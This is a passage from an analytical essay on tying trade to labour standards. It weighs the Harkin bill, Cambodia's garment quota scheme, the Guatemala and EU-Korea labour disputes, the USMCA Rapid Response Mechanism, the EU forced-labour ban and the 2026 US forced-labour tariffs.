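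2. Does the rule bind its authors? The critics' complaints about American sweatshops and union law would have had less force if the United States had accepted the same scrutiny.
3. Who judges? A government that hears its own complaint can favour its own industries or allies.
4. Does the penalty fit the breach? The Havana Charter would have limited retaliation to offsetting a loss, whereas a ban on a whole industry also hits factories that did nothing wrong.
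5. Do poor countries get help to comply? Without it, a rich country can satisfy its conscience at someone else's expense.

The table applies these questions to the Harkin bill, as Lim describes it, and to the scheme Barry and Reddy designed to answer the critics. Joining their scheme would be voluntary, and a new agency run jointly by the WTO and the ILO would hear complaints.

| Test | Harkin bill | Barry and Reddy's scheme |
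|---|---|---|
| Compliance removes the barrier | Only if the whole industry stops using child labour | Yes, and it earns extra market access |
| Binds its authors | No, it covers only foreign industries | Yes, rich members also answer for their firms' conduct abroad |
| Who judges | The US Secretary of Labor | The joint agency |
| Penalty fits the breach | No, a total import ban | Mostly rewards, with trade limits only for severe and systematic failures |
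| Help to comply | None | Required |

The Harkin bill does badly on all five, even if its sponsors sincerely cared about children. Barry and Reddy's scheme does well because they designed it to meet these objections. It is politically weak, though, because rich countries would have to open their markets further and pay part of the cost, and the industries and unions that most wanted a social clause had the least reason to agree to that.

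The clause that the United States wanted at the WTO is harder to judge because nobody ever drafted it. A WTO panel would have ruled on breaches more fairly than the US Secretary of Labor. Clinton wanted breaches to lead to trade sanctions, but the formal American proposals did not specify how severe the sanctions would be or who would pay for compliance. The United States had also ratified few of the core conventions itself. Without a text, neither critics nor supporters could settle whether the clause was disguised protectionism.

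## Did labour clauses work where they were adopted?

The WTO never adopted a social clause, but governments put labour conditions into many smaller arrangements, and some of these are now old enough to judge. The better ones improved conditions in particular workplaces or helped change specific laws. There is much less evidence that they raised labour standards across whole countries.

Governments have mostly used three instruments to tie trade to labour standards. A trade preference is a low tariff that a rich country grants to poorer ones and can withdraw on its own. A trade agreement binds both sides to labour promises, usually with a procedure for complaints. An import ban applies to the goods, so it can keep out a shirt sewn with forced labour whatever the exporting government has promised.

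Trade preferences have a mixed record. The threat of losing American preferences helped produce the 1995 agreement on Honduras's factory zones. The European Union withdrew its preferences from Belarus, which went on suppressing unions. A government that fears independent unions may accept losing some exports to keep them weak. Withdrawing preferences can also miss the industry at fault. The United States suspended Bangladesh's preferences in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The preferences had never covered most clothing, so the garment factories lost almost nothing.

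### Cambodia: extra quota for better factories

In January 1999, when rich countries still had quotas on clothing imports, the United States and Cambodia signed a three-year agreement that tied the size of Cambodia's quota to conditions in its garment factories. The quota could grow by up to 14% a year if the Cambodian government supported compliance with its own labour code and the core labour standards, according to the ILO's *First Synthesis Report on the Working Conditions Situation in Cambodia's Garment Sector* (2001).

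The two governments extended the arrangement after its first term. The United States raised the quota by 9% in 2002, 12% in 2003 and 14% in 2004, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *Safeguarding the Cambodian dream*. Because the size of the increase could vary, American officials could reward partial progress. With a tariff preference, they could only have kept it or withdrawn it.

They also needed to know what was happening inside the factories. The ILO took on this job in 2000, although its usual supervisory bodies cannot inspect workplaces. Its monitors found no forced or child labour, but found that factories often paid the wrong wages and many exceeded the legal limit on overtime. The Maquila Solidarity Network, a Canadian campaign group, reported that some discriminated against union members. In April 2004, after return visits, the ILO published a report on what had changed at 62 of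 65 factories it had examined earlier.

The scheme's obvious weakness was that the extra quota went to the country as a whole. If one factory out of 200 kept cheating its workers, it could still export more thanks to the other 199. Polaski's *Combining global and local forces* (2005) credits the Cambodian government with stopping some producers from free-riding. According to Human Rights Watch, factories have to take part in the monitoring to get an export licence. Polaski judged the project largely successful. She had been the US State Department's envoy on international labour, so she was not a detached observer, but the rising quotas suggest that American officials saw progress at the time.

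The reward of extra quota disappeared when the worldwide quota system ended at the close of 2004 and Cambodia could export as much as it liked. It now had to compete on cost with large producers such as China and India. Its garment industry survived, and so did the monitoring, which the ILO now runs with the World Bank's private-sector arm as Better Factories Cambodia. The programme covered 536 garment factories in January 2015, but Human Rights Watch says it lost influence once the trade incentives had gone. Factories still had to admit inspectors to get an export licence, but the inspectors' findings no longer affected how much Cambodia could sell to the United States.

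### Guatemala: violations without a proven effect on trade

The 2004 free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA-DR) relied on a legal promise instead of a reward. Each government agreed not to persistently fail to enforce its labour laws "in a manner affecting trade". A complaining government therefore had to prove that the other had failed to enforce its laws, that the failures formed a pattern, and that they affected trade.

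The AFL-CIO and six Guatemalan workers' organisations asked the US government to act in April 2008. Their complaint became the first labour case that the United States took to dispute settlement under a trade agreement. The two governments signed an enforcement plan in 2013, but Guatemala failed to carry out key parts of it. The United States restarted the case in September 2014, and an arbitrator resigned partway through. According to *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*, published by the International Labor Rights Forum (ILRF), the panel ruled on 14 June 2017, nine years after the unions filed.

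The panel agreed that Guatemala had repeatedly failed to enforce its labour law, but it ruled for Guatemala because the United States had not proved that the failures affected trade by giving employers a competitive advantage.

It is very hard to prove that a failure to enforce labour law has affected trade. Suppose a clothing factory sacks a union organiser, a court orders her reinstatement, the owner ignores the order and the labour ministry does nothing. The government has clearly failed to enforce the law, but nobody can say how much this lowers the price of a shirt. Economists with data on more than a hundred countries have struggled to find any effect of union rights on exports, and the panel was asking for similar evidence about a few employers.

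There is a case for the trade requirement, because without one a trade agreement gives each government a say in labour disputes abroad that have nothing to do with trade. But the panel could have set a lower bar, and *Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (2021) describes the panel's reading as relatively narrow. Critics also objected to the choice of panellists. According to ILRF's *Labor Experts Censure "Wrong Turn" in CAFTA Arbitration Decision*, two of the three were trade lawyers with no experience of labour law.

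The decision was final. Only four labour complaints have gone forward under the agreement, according to Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026). American negotiators responded to the defeat in their later agreement with Mexico and Canada, under which panels presume that a labour violation affects trade unless the accused government proves otherwise.

### South Korea: a clause without sanctions

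The EU's 2011 trade agreement with South Korea had weaker penalties than the Central American one but stronger obligations. South Korea promised to respect freedom of association and to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the fundamental ILO conventions. If it broke these promises, a panel of experts could make recommendations, but the EU could not raise tariffs.

The EU requested a panel in July 2019. South Korea argued, much as Guatemala had, that the EU had to show a connection with trade. The panel disagreed, reasoning that a promise to ratify ILO conventions makes little sense if it covers only the parts of labour law that affect trade. In January 2021 it found that South Korea's union law fell short and recommended changes, including to the rules on who could join a union or hold office in one. It was more lenient on ratification, recognising that South Korea had made the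 efforts it had promised, according to Steptoe's *The EU-Korea FTA Labor Dispute*.

In April 2021 South Korea ratified the ILO conventions on forced labour (No. 29), freedom of association (No. 87) and collective bargaining (No. 98). It had then ratified all eight conventions that the ILO classed as fundamental at the time, except the 1957 convention on forced labour.

*The EU-Korea Labour Dispute* credits the dispute with South Korea's ratifications and its changes to union law. The panel's report can't have caused all of these, because parliament amended the union laws at the end of 2020, before the report came out. The government complained that the panel had not taken the main amendment into account, according to Asia Business Daily's *Expert Panel*. But the dispute had begun much earlier, so it may well have led parliament to act sooner.

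South Korean unions had also campaigned for years for the same conventions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Decades-long campaign by unions leads to ratification of core ILO conventions* (2021). The European pressure probably worked because it helped South Koreans who already wanted the change. The same pressure would have had less domestic campaigning to support in Belarus, where the unions' leaders were in prison.

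The European Trade Union Confederation was less impressed, pointing out in *Korea trade breach shows need for EU sanctions over labour violations* that South Korea had made little progress in the ten years since signing. The case is fair evidence that a clause without sanctions can work on a democracy that cares about its reputation, though the clause took a long time to work here.

### Mexico: penalties for single factories

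The United States, Mexico and Canada replaced their 1994 free trade agreement in July 2020 with the USMCA, which has the most forceful labour procedure in any large trade deal. Its Rapid Response Mechanism lets the United States act against one Mexican factory, mine or call centre that denies workers the right to organise or bargain. Canada has a similar arrangement with Mexico. The mechanism leaves out farms and covers only workplaces that export or compete with traded goods or services in certain priority sectors. It works as follows:

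1. Anyone may petition a US government committee, which has 30 days to decide whether there is credible evidence of a violation.
2. If there is, the United States asks Mexico to review the case. It can also tell its customs service to stop finalising the duties on the plant's goods, so importers don't know what they will eventually owe.
3. Mexico has 10 days to decide whether to investigate, and 45 days from the request to finish.
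4. If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments consult for 10 days and try to agree on a remedy.
5. If they can't agree, the United States may ask for a panel of labour experts. If the panel finds a violation, the United States may withdraw the plant's tariff preferences or penalise its goods. After repeated violations, it may refuse them entry.

Importers come under pressure at the second step, before any ruling. On 20 October 2026, a union and 11 workers filed a petition about Polygroup, which makes Christmas decorations and swimming pools in Chihuahua. On 19 November, the United States requested a review and suspended the final settlement of duties on the plant's goods. This was the 54th use of the mechanism, according to El Economista's *EU activa el Mecanismo Laboral de Respuesta Rápida del T-MEC contra Polygroup* (2026).

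Mexico's labour ministry counted 52 cases a week earlier, 33 of them closed. La Capital's *STPS defiende avances del T-MEC y rechaza interpretación de casos* (2026) reports that the ministry found no sign of a violation in 14 of the 49 investigations it had finished.

#### What have workers gained?

Remedies are often specific. At Alimentos Grole, a company in Sonora, management rehired nine dismissed workers with full back pay, paid severance to two others, disbanded a workers' committee aligned with the company and agreed to let an outside union into the plant. The United States closed the case in October 2026, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a guide from an association of customs compliance professionals.

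At a General Motors plant in Silao with about 6,500 employees, the mechanism helped to secure a fair vote on the union contract. Workers then formed an independent union, which won a pay rise of 8.5%. Brookings reports that by September 2024 the car industry's 19 cases had led to eight major contracts covering 21,348 workers. These raised pay by an average of 8.5% when inflation was 5.5%. Wages were also rising elsewhere in Mexico, so the mechanism may not have caused the whole difference.

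Workers gained a new union, a new or revised contract, or both in 11 of the 32 cases concluded by August 2025. One company, VU Manufacturas, was facing bankruptcy before the petitions against it and shut its factory instead of bargaining with an independent union.

The US government said in July 2025 that the mechanism had benefited nearly 45,000 workers and won them more than $6 million in back pay and benefits. An equal share would be only about $135 each, so most of these workers must have benefited in some other way, such as through a fair union election. Mexico has more than five million manufacturing workers. El Economista's *Mecanismo de Respuesta Rápida alcanza al 1% de la fuerza laboral* (2026) reports that the American steelworkers' union puts the mechanism's reach at 1% of the workforce in mining and manufacturing, and that average wages in the export industries have kept to their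 earlier trend.

Some effects don't appear in these figures. An independent union organised a 3M factory in San Luis Potosí without filing a case, and Brookings thinks fear of a case may have made managers more willing to deal with the union.

#### Is it still rapid?

The mechanism has slowed considerably. The figures below, grouped by the year each case began, come from El Economista's *Mecanismo Laboral del T-MEC triplica sus tiempos y acumula récord histórico* (2026).

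| Year filed | Cases | Days to a resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 62 and 133 |
| 2022 | 3 | 6 to 87 |
| 2023 | 13 | 44 to 371 |
| 2024 | 11 | up to 580 |
| 2025 | 14 | up to 353, with several still open in September 2026 |

ICPA puts the typical time from petition to resolution at roughly 75 days. This fits the early cases but seems too short for many of the later ones. One reason is that remedies take much longer to carry out than to agree on. At the Akwel Juárez plant in Chihuahua, the Mexican government found a violation within 45 days of the American request. The remedial work then lasted until January 2026, and the United States closed the case in September, almost two years after the petition. That is slow for a mechanism meant to be rapid, but still far quicker than the Guatemalan case.

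Few cases reach a panel ruling. Panels found violations at the call-centre company Atento Servicios in August 2025 and at the Camino Rojo mine in March 2026. A third panel decided it had no jurisdiction over the San Martín mine.

#### Is it fair to Mexico?

The mechanism barely binds the United States, which uses it most. The United States can bring a claim against any covered workplace in Mexico, but Mexico can bring one only against an American workplace already under an enforced order from the US labour board. Every case so far has been about a workplace in Mexico.

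Employers also complain about the procedure. At a union convention in December 2026, Juan Carlos de la Vega, a lawyer for employers, said that companies may not see the complaint against them and that a screenshot or voice message taken out of context can count as strong evidence. El Economista's *Patrones y sindicatos urgen una revisión trilateral para el Mecanismo Laboral* (2026) reports that union leaders there joined employers in asking for stricter rules of proof. But the Confederation of Mexican Workers, one of the long-established unions that independent unions are trying to displace, hosted the convention, so their support doesn't show that Mexican workers in general dislike the mechanism.

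It can be hard to tell who is right, as in the case of the tyre maker Corporación de Occidente. In January 2026 Mexico concluded that the company had not denied workers their rights. The two governments later agreed on a remedy anyway, offering twelve dismissed workers either their jobs back with full pay or severance. Mexico's investigators may have missed something, or the two governments may simply have wanted to settle.

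American motives are mixed here too. In September 2026 the United States opened a case against a Yokohama tyre factory in Coahuila, where petitioners alleged that the company had dismissed workers unlawfully and kept out an independent union. In announcing the case, the United States also mentioned that Yokohama had recently closed its factory in Virginia and laid off nearly 600 people. The alleged violations may be real, but a Mexican reader might well wonder whether they or the lost American jobs prompted the case.

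#### Where the mechanism stands after the 2026 review

The three governments held the agreement's first six-year review on 1 July 2026. The United States refused to extend the agreement for a new 16-year term, so the governments will review it every year until 2036. The labour chapter and the mechanism remain in force unchanged, and the United States opened several new cases in the autumn. Its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, expects the harder labour questions to wait until 2027 and possibly to need Congress. American unions want a stronger mechanism, while Mexican employers want more protection from it, so quick agreement on changes seems unlikely.

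### The EU's ban on forced-labour products

An import ban avoids some of these arguments because the exporting government doesn't have to agree to anything. The EU adopted a broad ban in Regulation 2024/3015, which covers products made wholly or partly with forced labour at any stage of the supply chain. A shirt is banned if forced workers picked the cotton, even if no forced workers sewed it.

The regulation entered into force in December 2024 but will not apply until 14 December 2027. The European Commission published guidelines for companies on 26 June 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The Commission will handle suspected forced labour outside the EU, and national authorities will handle cases inside it.

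The EU's ban on goods made with forced labour is harder to call protectionist than most trade measures on labour. It applies to goods made in Europe as well as to imports, and Covington's *European Commission Publishes Forced Labour Regulation Guidelines* (2026) notes that it forbids exporting them too. It does not single out a country or industry. Squire Patton Boggs' *What to Expect From the New Forced Labour Regulation* contrasts this with the American Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which mainly targets products from particular regions. A company can also get a ban on its product lifted by showing that it has removed forced labour from the supply chain.

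Enforcing the ban will be difficult. Investigators will have to trace materials through countries whose governments may refuse them entry, as Myanmar refused the ILO's commission. The ban could also divert goods without freeing anyone, if a supplier sends its forced-labour cotton to other markets and its clean cotton to Europe. Nobody can yet say how well the ban works. The United States has begun to press other countries to adopt import bans, by putting tariffs on 60 economies in July 2026.

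### What do the cross-country studies find?

Comparisons of large numbers of trade agreements have found less encouraging results than the best individual cases. Kareem (2024), in *How do labour provisions in trade agreements affect decent work?*, used data on workers' rights in 125 countries that had agreements with the EU or the United States. Labour provisions in EU agreements reduced violations of workers' rights, while those in American agreements did not reduce the total. This is surprising if sanctions make labour provisions effective, because American agreements usually allow sanctions and EU agreements traditionally have not.

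Another study, described in World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements*, found no effect from unenforceable labour provisions. Enforceable ones made no significant difference either, except that workers' representation got worse under agreements that did not involve the EU. Neither study found that American-style enforcement improved rights across countries, but their findings differ on whether the EU's approach did.

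These results are weaker evidence against labour clauses than they appear. Many clauses have gone unused, and an unused clause is unlikely to change much. Even the Mexican mechanism reaches only about one worker in a hundred in the main industries it covers, so a study of national averages could easily miss real gains at individual plants. Selection is also a problem, because governments choose their trade partners. If the United States asks for tougher clauses from countries with worse records, those clauses will be correlated with bad conditions that they did not cause.

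In *Can trade agreements be a friend to labour?*, published in The Strategist, the economist Rodrik argues that the core labour standards do not hold back poor countries' development. He thinks the real danger is that labour provisions remain "largely cosmetic".

The evidence on trade flows is more reassuring, with no sign that labour clauses hurt trade. An ILO study found that agreements with labour provisions increased the value of trade by 28% on average, compared with 26% for agreements without them, according to Workday Magazine's *Labor provisions in trade agreements don't hurt business, study finds*. The gap is too small to show that the clauses help trade. These averages could hide losses for some poor exporters, but Raess's research makes this less likely, since it found that labour clauses were associated with higher exports from developing countries with weak labour protection.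 This also suggests that the clauses have done little to keep out cheap goods, even if some governments intended them to.

### Which design features went with compliance?

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of one feature from another, but they differ in useful ways.

| Case | Target | Who checked | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | One export industry | ILO monitors | Extra quota | Three quota increases, then weaker monitoring |
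| Guatemala | National law enforcement | Panel of arbitrators | Possible fine | Guatemala won after nine years |
| South Korea | National law | Panel of experts | Public findings | New union laws and three ratifications |
| Mexico | Single workplaces | Mexican labour ministry, sometimes a panel | Uncertain duties, then penalties | Reinstatements and some new unions |

A narrow complaint seems to help most where the problem is enforcement. A complaint about nine dismissed workers can end with those nine people back at work, and anyone can check whether they are. The penalty also falls on the employer responsible, whereas withdrawing a country's trade preferences hurts good and bad employers alike. But the government must catch offenders one at a time. A broad complaint makes more sense when the law itself is bad, as in South Korea, because parliament can fix it for everyone at once.

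The main evidence for an independent monitor comes from Cambodia, where neither government had to rely on the other's account of factory conditions. In Mexico, an American committee makes the accusation and the Mexican labour ministry usually investigates it, and the two can reach opposite conclusions. In November 2026, Mexico cleared a textile company, Carolina Performance Fabrics, after the United States had found credible evidence against it. A neutral inspector could help settle such disputes. The panel on the Camino Rojo mine sent people to check conditions on site, but only after the case had gone through all the earlier steps.

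Rewards look promising, but there is little evidence on them. Cambodia sold about two-thirds of its garment exports to the United States, so extra US quota was unusually valuable. Few importers could offer anything comparable today, since tariffs on many goods are already low. The Cambodian scheme also shows that a reward has to last. An importer can hold a penalty in reserve for years at no cost, but once a reward ends, the exporter has less reason to comply.

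The best time to ask for a new labour law seems to be before a trade agreement takes effect, while the other country still wants something. Before ratifying its trade agreement with Morocco, the United States made the country raise its minimum working age from 12 to 15 and cut its maximum working week from 48 to 44 hours, according to Global Trade Magazine's *Laboring for Trade*. Mexico rewrote its labour law in 2019, the year before the USMCA took effect, giving workers a secret vote on their union contracts and moving labour disputes to new courts. South Korea, which got its trade agreement first, took another ten years to ratify the three conventions.

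The Mexican reform had other causes besides trade pressure. Unions had complained to the ILO in 2009, and Mexico had changed its constitution in 2017, partly because of demands at home. Trade pressure also fails if the deal collapses. In the 2010s the United States sought labour reforms from Vietnam and Malaysia as part of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, but it lost that leverage when it withdrew from the agreement.

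Early action also does more to get laws passed than to keep them enforced. Funding for Mexico's new labour institutions fell in 2025, and the United States cut its support for groups such as the Solidarity Center, which helps Mexican workers use the mechanism. Established unions that lack real democracy still hold power in most of Mexico's unionised workplaces.

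## What did the American forced-labour tariffs of 2026 do?

On 24 July 2026 the United States began charging an extra tariff of 10% or 12.5% on most imports from 60 economies because, it said, they had failed to keep goods made with forced labour out of their own markets. These economies supply 99.4% of American imports. Earlier labour cases under trade agreements had each concerned one country or one workplace.

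Within months, more than a dozen governments adopted or promised bans on forced-labour goods. But no economy escaped the tariff altogether by doing so, and there is very little sign so far that the new bans have stopped any goods.

### How did the tariffs come about?

In 2025 President Donald Trump put tariffs on most of the country's trading partners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Trump replaced them with a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which limits such tariffs to 150 days.

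On 12 March, 20 days after the ruling, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened 60 investigations under Section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that USTR finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. USTR (2026) reports that it consulted more than 45 governments, and on 2 June it found against all 60 economies. It held a second round of hearings in July and announced the final rates on 23 July. *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed on 60 U.S. Trading Partners* (2026) notes that the new duties began at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July, as the temporary 10% tariff expired.

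The timing makes it hard to believe that forced labour was the main reason for the tariffs. Steptoe's *From IEEPA to Section 301* reports that the government also kept most of the exemptions from the earlier tariffs. Charita Libao Castro, who led USTR's work on forced labour before she retired, thinks outsiders could easily see that the government's real concern was something else. But in *Make the Forced Labor 301 Tariffs a Win for Workers* (2026), she urges labour groups to use the tariffs. Rules of the Chain's *The USTR Section 301 Forced Labor Investigation* calls the investigation a pretext too, but points out that this doesn't make the tariffs illegal or a bad idea.

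### What did the United States penalise?

The tariffs penalised governments for failing to ban imports made with forced labour, not for using forced labour or allowing it at home. Suppose country A has almost no forced labour but does not check where its cotton comes from, while country B tolerates forced labour on its own farms but bans imports made with it. The tariff would be 12.5% on A's goods and 10% on B's.

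The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Can Tariffs Actually Reduce Forced Labor?* (2026) gives the examples of Iraq and Libya, which have some of the highest estimated rates of forced labour in the world. Both face a 12.5% tariff for failing to police their imports. Either could qualify for the lower rate by banning imports made with forced labour, without freeing anyone at home.

The United States still has a good reason to care what other countries import. If it alone bans cotton from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state imposes forced labour on Uyghurs, a trader can send the cotton through a neighbouring country and hide its origin. A company can also run two supply chains, one free of forced labour for the United States and a cheaper one for everyone else. Both become harder as more countries adopt bans. This is a strong argument for asking other governments to ban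 goods made with forced labour, but a weaker one for taxing almost everything they export.

### Who pays which rate?

| Economies | Extra tariff |
|---|---|
| In Asia: India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Jordan. In the Americas: Canada, Mexico, Guatemala, Honduras, El Salvador, Ecuador, Argentina, Trinidad and Tobago. In Europe: United Kingdom | 10% |
| European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | For certain products, 10% or 12.5% minus the usual tariff |
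| The other 38, including Brazil and China | 12.5% |

The economies in the first row have a ban, a partial ban or a promise of one in a trade deal with the United States. For those in the second row, the usual tariff counts towards the total. For example, if the total rate on a Japanese product is 12.5% and the usual tariff is 4%, the extra charge is 8.5%.

An economy that moves from the 12.5% group to the 10% group still faces four fifths of the full tariff. On $1 million of shirts, the tariff falls from $125,000 to $100,000. If a country in each group sells the same shirt at the same price, the shirt from the 10% country costs an American importer about 2.2% less, duty included. That could decide an order in an industry with thin margins, but the advantage disappears once the other country adopts a ban too.

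Product exemptions can reduce a country's tariffs much more than the lower rate does. USTR exempted certain products from 13 economies to encourage them to adopt or enforce bans. If half of a country's exports were exempt, its average extra tariff would be 5% instead of the lower rate of 10%. The full rate is 12.5%.

These exemptions seem to have depended more on trade deals than on bans. Ten of the 13 economies had promised a ban in an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the Trump administration offered to governments seeking relief from its earlier tariffs. The other three were the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. India, Pakistan, Honduras, Sri Lanka and Trinidad and Tobago had imposed bans without promising them in such a deal, and none received these exemptions.

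Other exemptions apply whatever a government does about forced labour, covering goods already subject to national security tariffs, some raw materials, and products that the United States can't produce or buy elsewhere in sufficient quantity. As a result, the 12.5% tariff applies to only about 23.1% of Brazil's exports to the United States, according to *巴西诉诸WTO挑战美国301条款，两项措施最高涉37.5%关税税率* (Feng, 2026). Averaged over all of Brazil's exports to the United States, the tariff is about 2.9%. Brazil also faces a 25% tariff over digital payments, deforestation and other disputes, and both tariffs apply to 16.5% of its exports.

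### The American case

Announcing the tariffs, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that "decades of moral suasion have not eradicated forced labor" from supply chains. The ILO's experience supports him, since Myanmar's army kept using forced labour through years of reports and resolutions. Greer also argued that forced labour lowers foreign producers' costs and so takes sales from American companies that pay their workers.

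Some campaigners agreed with at least part of this. ATEST, an American alliance against slavery and trafficking, welcomed the recognition that a government's failure to combat forced labour is an unfair trade practice. It also saw the investigations as a chance for countries to coordinate against goods shipped through intermediaries.

The government's weakest claim, made in its USTR fact sheet, is that the United States is the only country that has adopted such a ban and effectively enforces it. The American ban dates from 1930, but for 85 years it had an exception for goods that the country could not produce in sufficient quantity, which Castro says "gutted" it. She sees a similar exception in the new tariffs, because USTR gives up its leverage over a product if Americans can't easily get it elsewhere.

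Enforcement also seems to have weakened recently. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour, customs officers stopped about $1.77 billion of imports in the 2024 fiscal year but only $186 million in 2025. These figures come from *Section 301 Tariffs are Increasing Pressure on the Trade of Goods* (Olivieri, 2026), an article for an American manufacturing group that supports the tariffs. Imports may have fallen partly because companies had stopped buying from Xinjiang, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop of almost 90% in the value of goods stopped in one year.

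### What did the critics object to?

Brazil accused the United States of citing forced labour as a pretext for protectionism and of choosing to "manipulate an issue of great importance to human rights", according to Xinhua's *Brazil rejects new U.S. tariffs, to take action at WTO* (2026). China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, replied that China had always opposed forced labour and had sound laws against it. Its reply does not address Xinjiang or the American complaint about imports.

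Other governments mostly argued that they deserved better treatment. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Governments Make Their Case Against Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* quotes several of their submissions. Canada saw "no basis" for any extra duty because it already had an import ban and had introduced a bill in June to strengthen it. Japan stressed that it had kept its side of a 2025 trade agreement, which suggests that it saw the dispute as more about trade than forced labour. India sent written comments and asked to speak at the July hearing, but it also imposed an import ban, which lowered its rate from the proposed 12.5% to 10%.

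Campaigners for import bans had a different complaint. Laura Murphy, who wrote a blueprint for such bans with workers' groups, thought USTR should have given countries time to pass laws before imposing tariffs, or should have targeted particular goods. In CSIS's *A Global Forced Labor Import Regime Is Emerging*, she warns that blanket tariffs could cause layoffs and leave workers more vulnerable to forced labour. She also notes that USTR exempted coffee, paprika and many critical minerals, although forced labour is a known problem in their production.

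This is hard to reconcile with a campaign against forced labour. A campaigner would want to put pressure on the coffee trade whether or not Americans can grow coffee. A government trying to protect domestic producers has little reason to tax coffee, and one worried about prices has good reason to exempt it.

### Do the tariffs pass the five tests for disguised protection?

Unlike the social clause, the 2026 tariffs have a text to test, and they fail most of the five.

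**Compliance does not remove the tariff.** A government can lower its rate to 10%, but USTR has announced no way to reach zero. In June USTR proposed 10% for Cambodia and Guatemala because they had promised bans. Both then imposed bans and still got 10%. A promise, a partial ban and a full ban all receive the same rate, so a government that has promised a ban cannot lower its rate by going further.

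International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Will There Be Further Adjustments to the Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* (2026) explains that Section 301 has no set process for lowering a rate when a country reforms. However, under Trump's order, each tariff is "only for the purpose of obtaining the elimination" of the practice in question. A country that had clearly ended the practice could ask an American court to enforce that wording.

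The rule partly binds the United States too. It has its own ban on importing goods made with forced labour, which makes its position more consistent than in the 1990s, when it campaigned for union rights conventions it had not ratified. But nobody examines American enforcement the way USTR examined other countries' enforcement, and the United States has still not ratified the ILO's main forced labour convention, No. 29.

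USTR acted as both accuser and judge. At the President's direction, it investigated, reached the findings and set the tariff rates. Castro wants only economies that recognise and act on American findings about high-risk goods to get lower rates. This might improve enforcement, but it would give the United States a large say over what other countries may import from one another.

The tariffs are close to what Lim feared when he argued for a shared rule and a shared judge. But a social clause in the WTO probably would not have prevented them, because the United States was already bound by WTO limits on tariffs and imposed these anyway.

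**The tariffs do not target the factories that use forced labour.** A factory that treats its workers well faces the same tariff as one that uses forced labour if both make the same product in the same country. The tariff depends on what that country's government does about imports, and neither factory has much control over that.

**Governments get little help to comply.** USTR adopted the eight main elements of Murphy's blueprint as a benchmark for new bans, which gives governments some guidance. But they don't know what tariff their exports would face if they met it. Castro also says that the US government has cut staff and funding for its labour rights and anti-trafficking programmes.

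The Harkin bill would have let an industry back into the American market once it stopped using child labour. The 2026 tariffs are worse in that respect, although a 10% tariff does less damage than a complete ban. Their design gives Brazil good grounds to call them disguised protectionism.

### How many countries adopted import bans?

The pressure nonetheless changed laws quickly. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the number of bans worldwide rose from three to 13 between the start of the investigations and late July. Murphy lists 14 governments with newly adopted bans at about the same time, including India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Taiwan and Vietnam. Her count is a little uncertain because she lists Honduras and Israel both among these 14 and among the countries whose drafts still needed approval.

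By 5 August, Castro had counted 25 governments, plus the European Union, with bans in law or in preparation. Not all of these bans were responses to the tariffs, since the European Union had adopted its regulation in 2024 and Canada and Mexico had agreed to bans when they signed the USMCA. But most of the new laws came after March, and it is hard to think of a reason other than the tariffs for so many governments to act at once.

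Other countries have moved more slowly. South Africa began a public consultation. Thailand promised action as part of a trade deal with the United States, and the law firm Thompson Hine reports that the two governments announced on 17 November the "substantial conclusion" of their negotiations. Australia and Japan seemed less willing to do what the United States wanted, although they could afford to run a ban more easily than Cambodia could.

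Cambodia acted far faster than South Korea had on its ILO conventions. Its officials met the American committee on 15 May 2026, and it had a ban in force on 1 July. That left less than seven weeks to consult workers, train customs officers and decide what evidence would justify stopping a shipment. Three ministries share responsibility for the ban and can suspend an offender's right to import and export.

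### Has enforcement followed?

There is almost no evidence that governments are enforcing the new bans. About a week after USTR announced the tariffs, Murphy wrote that the other economies had yet to enforce theirs. Castro and Olivieri, both writing in August and both in favour of enforcement, name no shipment that any of the new bans had stopped. Some of the laws were only weeks old, but the tariffs also give governments little reason to hurry, because a country with a ban gets the same 10% whether or not it enforces it.

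Governments that want to enforce their bans will also find it hard. Investigators depend heavily on unions and campaign groups to find forced labour, and in many countries these groups are weak. The NYU centre thinks that some governments may simply copy American decisions about which goods to stop. Murphy worries that others will use their bans only against countries they dislike, or against companies that compete with friends of the government.

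A government that enforces a ban on forced-labour goods can get companies to compensate workers, as the American ban shows. Customs officials stop goods from a particular company and let them in again once the company has dealt with the abuse. Murphy cites a Taiwanese bicycle maker that repaid its workers' recruitment fees after officials blocked its products. The US customs agency says it has recovered $85 million in wages and fees for workers in such cases. Since 2018 it has lifted its restrictions on 16 companies, although labour groups dispute at least one of these decisions.

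An import ban helps workers less when the state itself imposes forced labour, as in Xinjiang or North Korea, because the workers can't leave when companies move their orders elsewhere. Wider adoption of bans would shrink the market for these goods, so the new laws could eventually matter a good deal if governments enforce them.

### The challenge in American courts

On 24 July, the day the tariffs took effect, the Liberty Justice Center, a law firm that represents small businesses, sued in the US Court of International Trade. Its central argument was that Trump was trying to bring back duties the Supreme Court had already ruled illegal (South China Morning Post, *US small businesses sue Trump administration over new ‘forced labour’ tariffs*, 2026).

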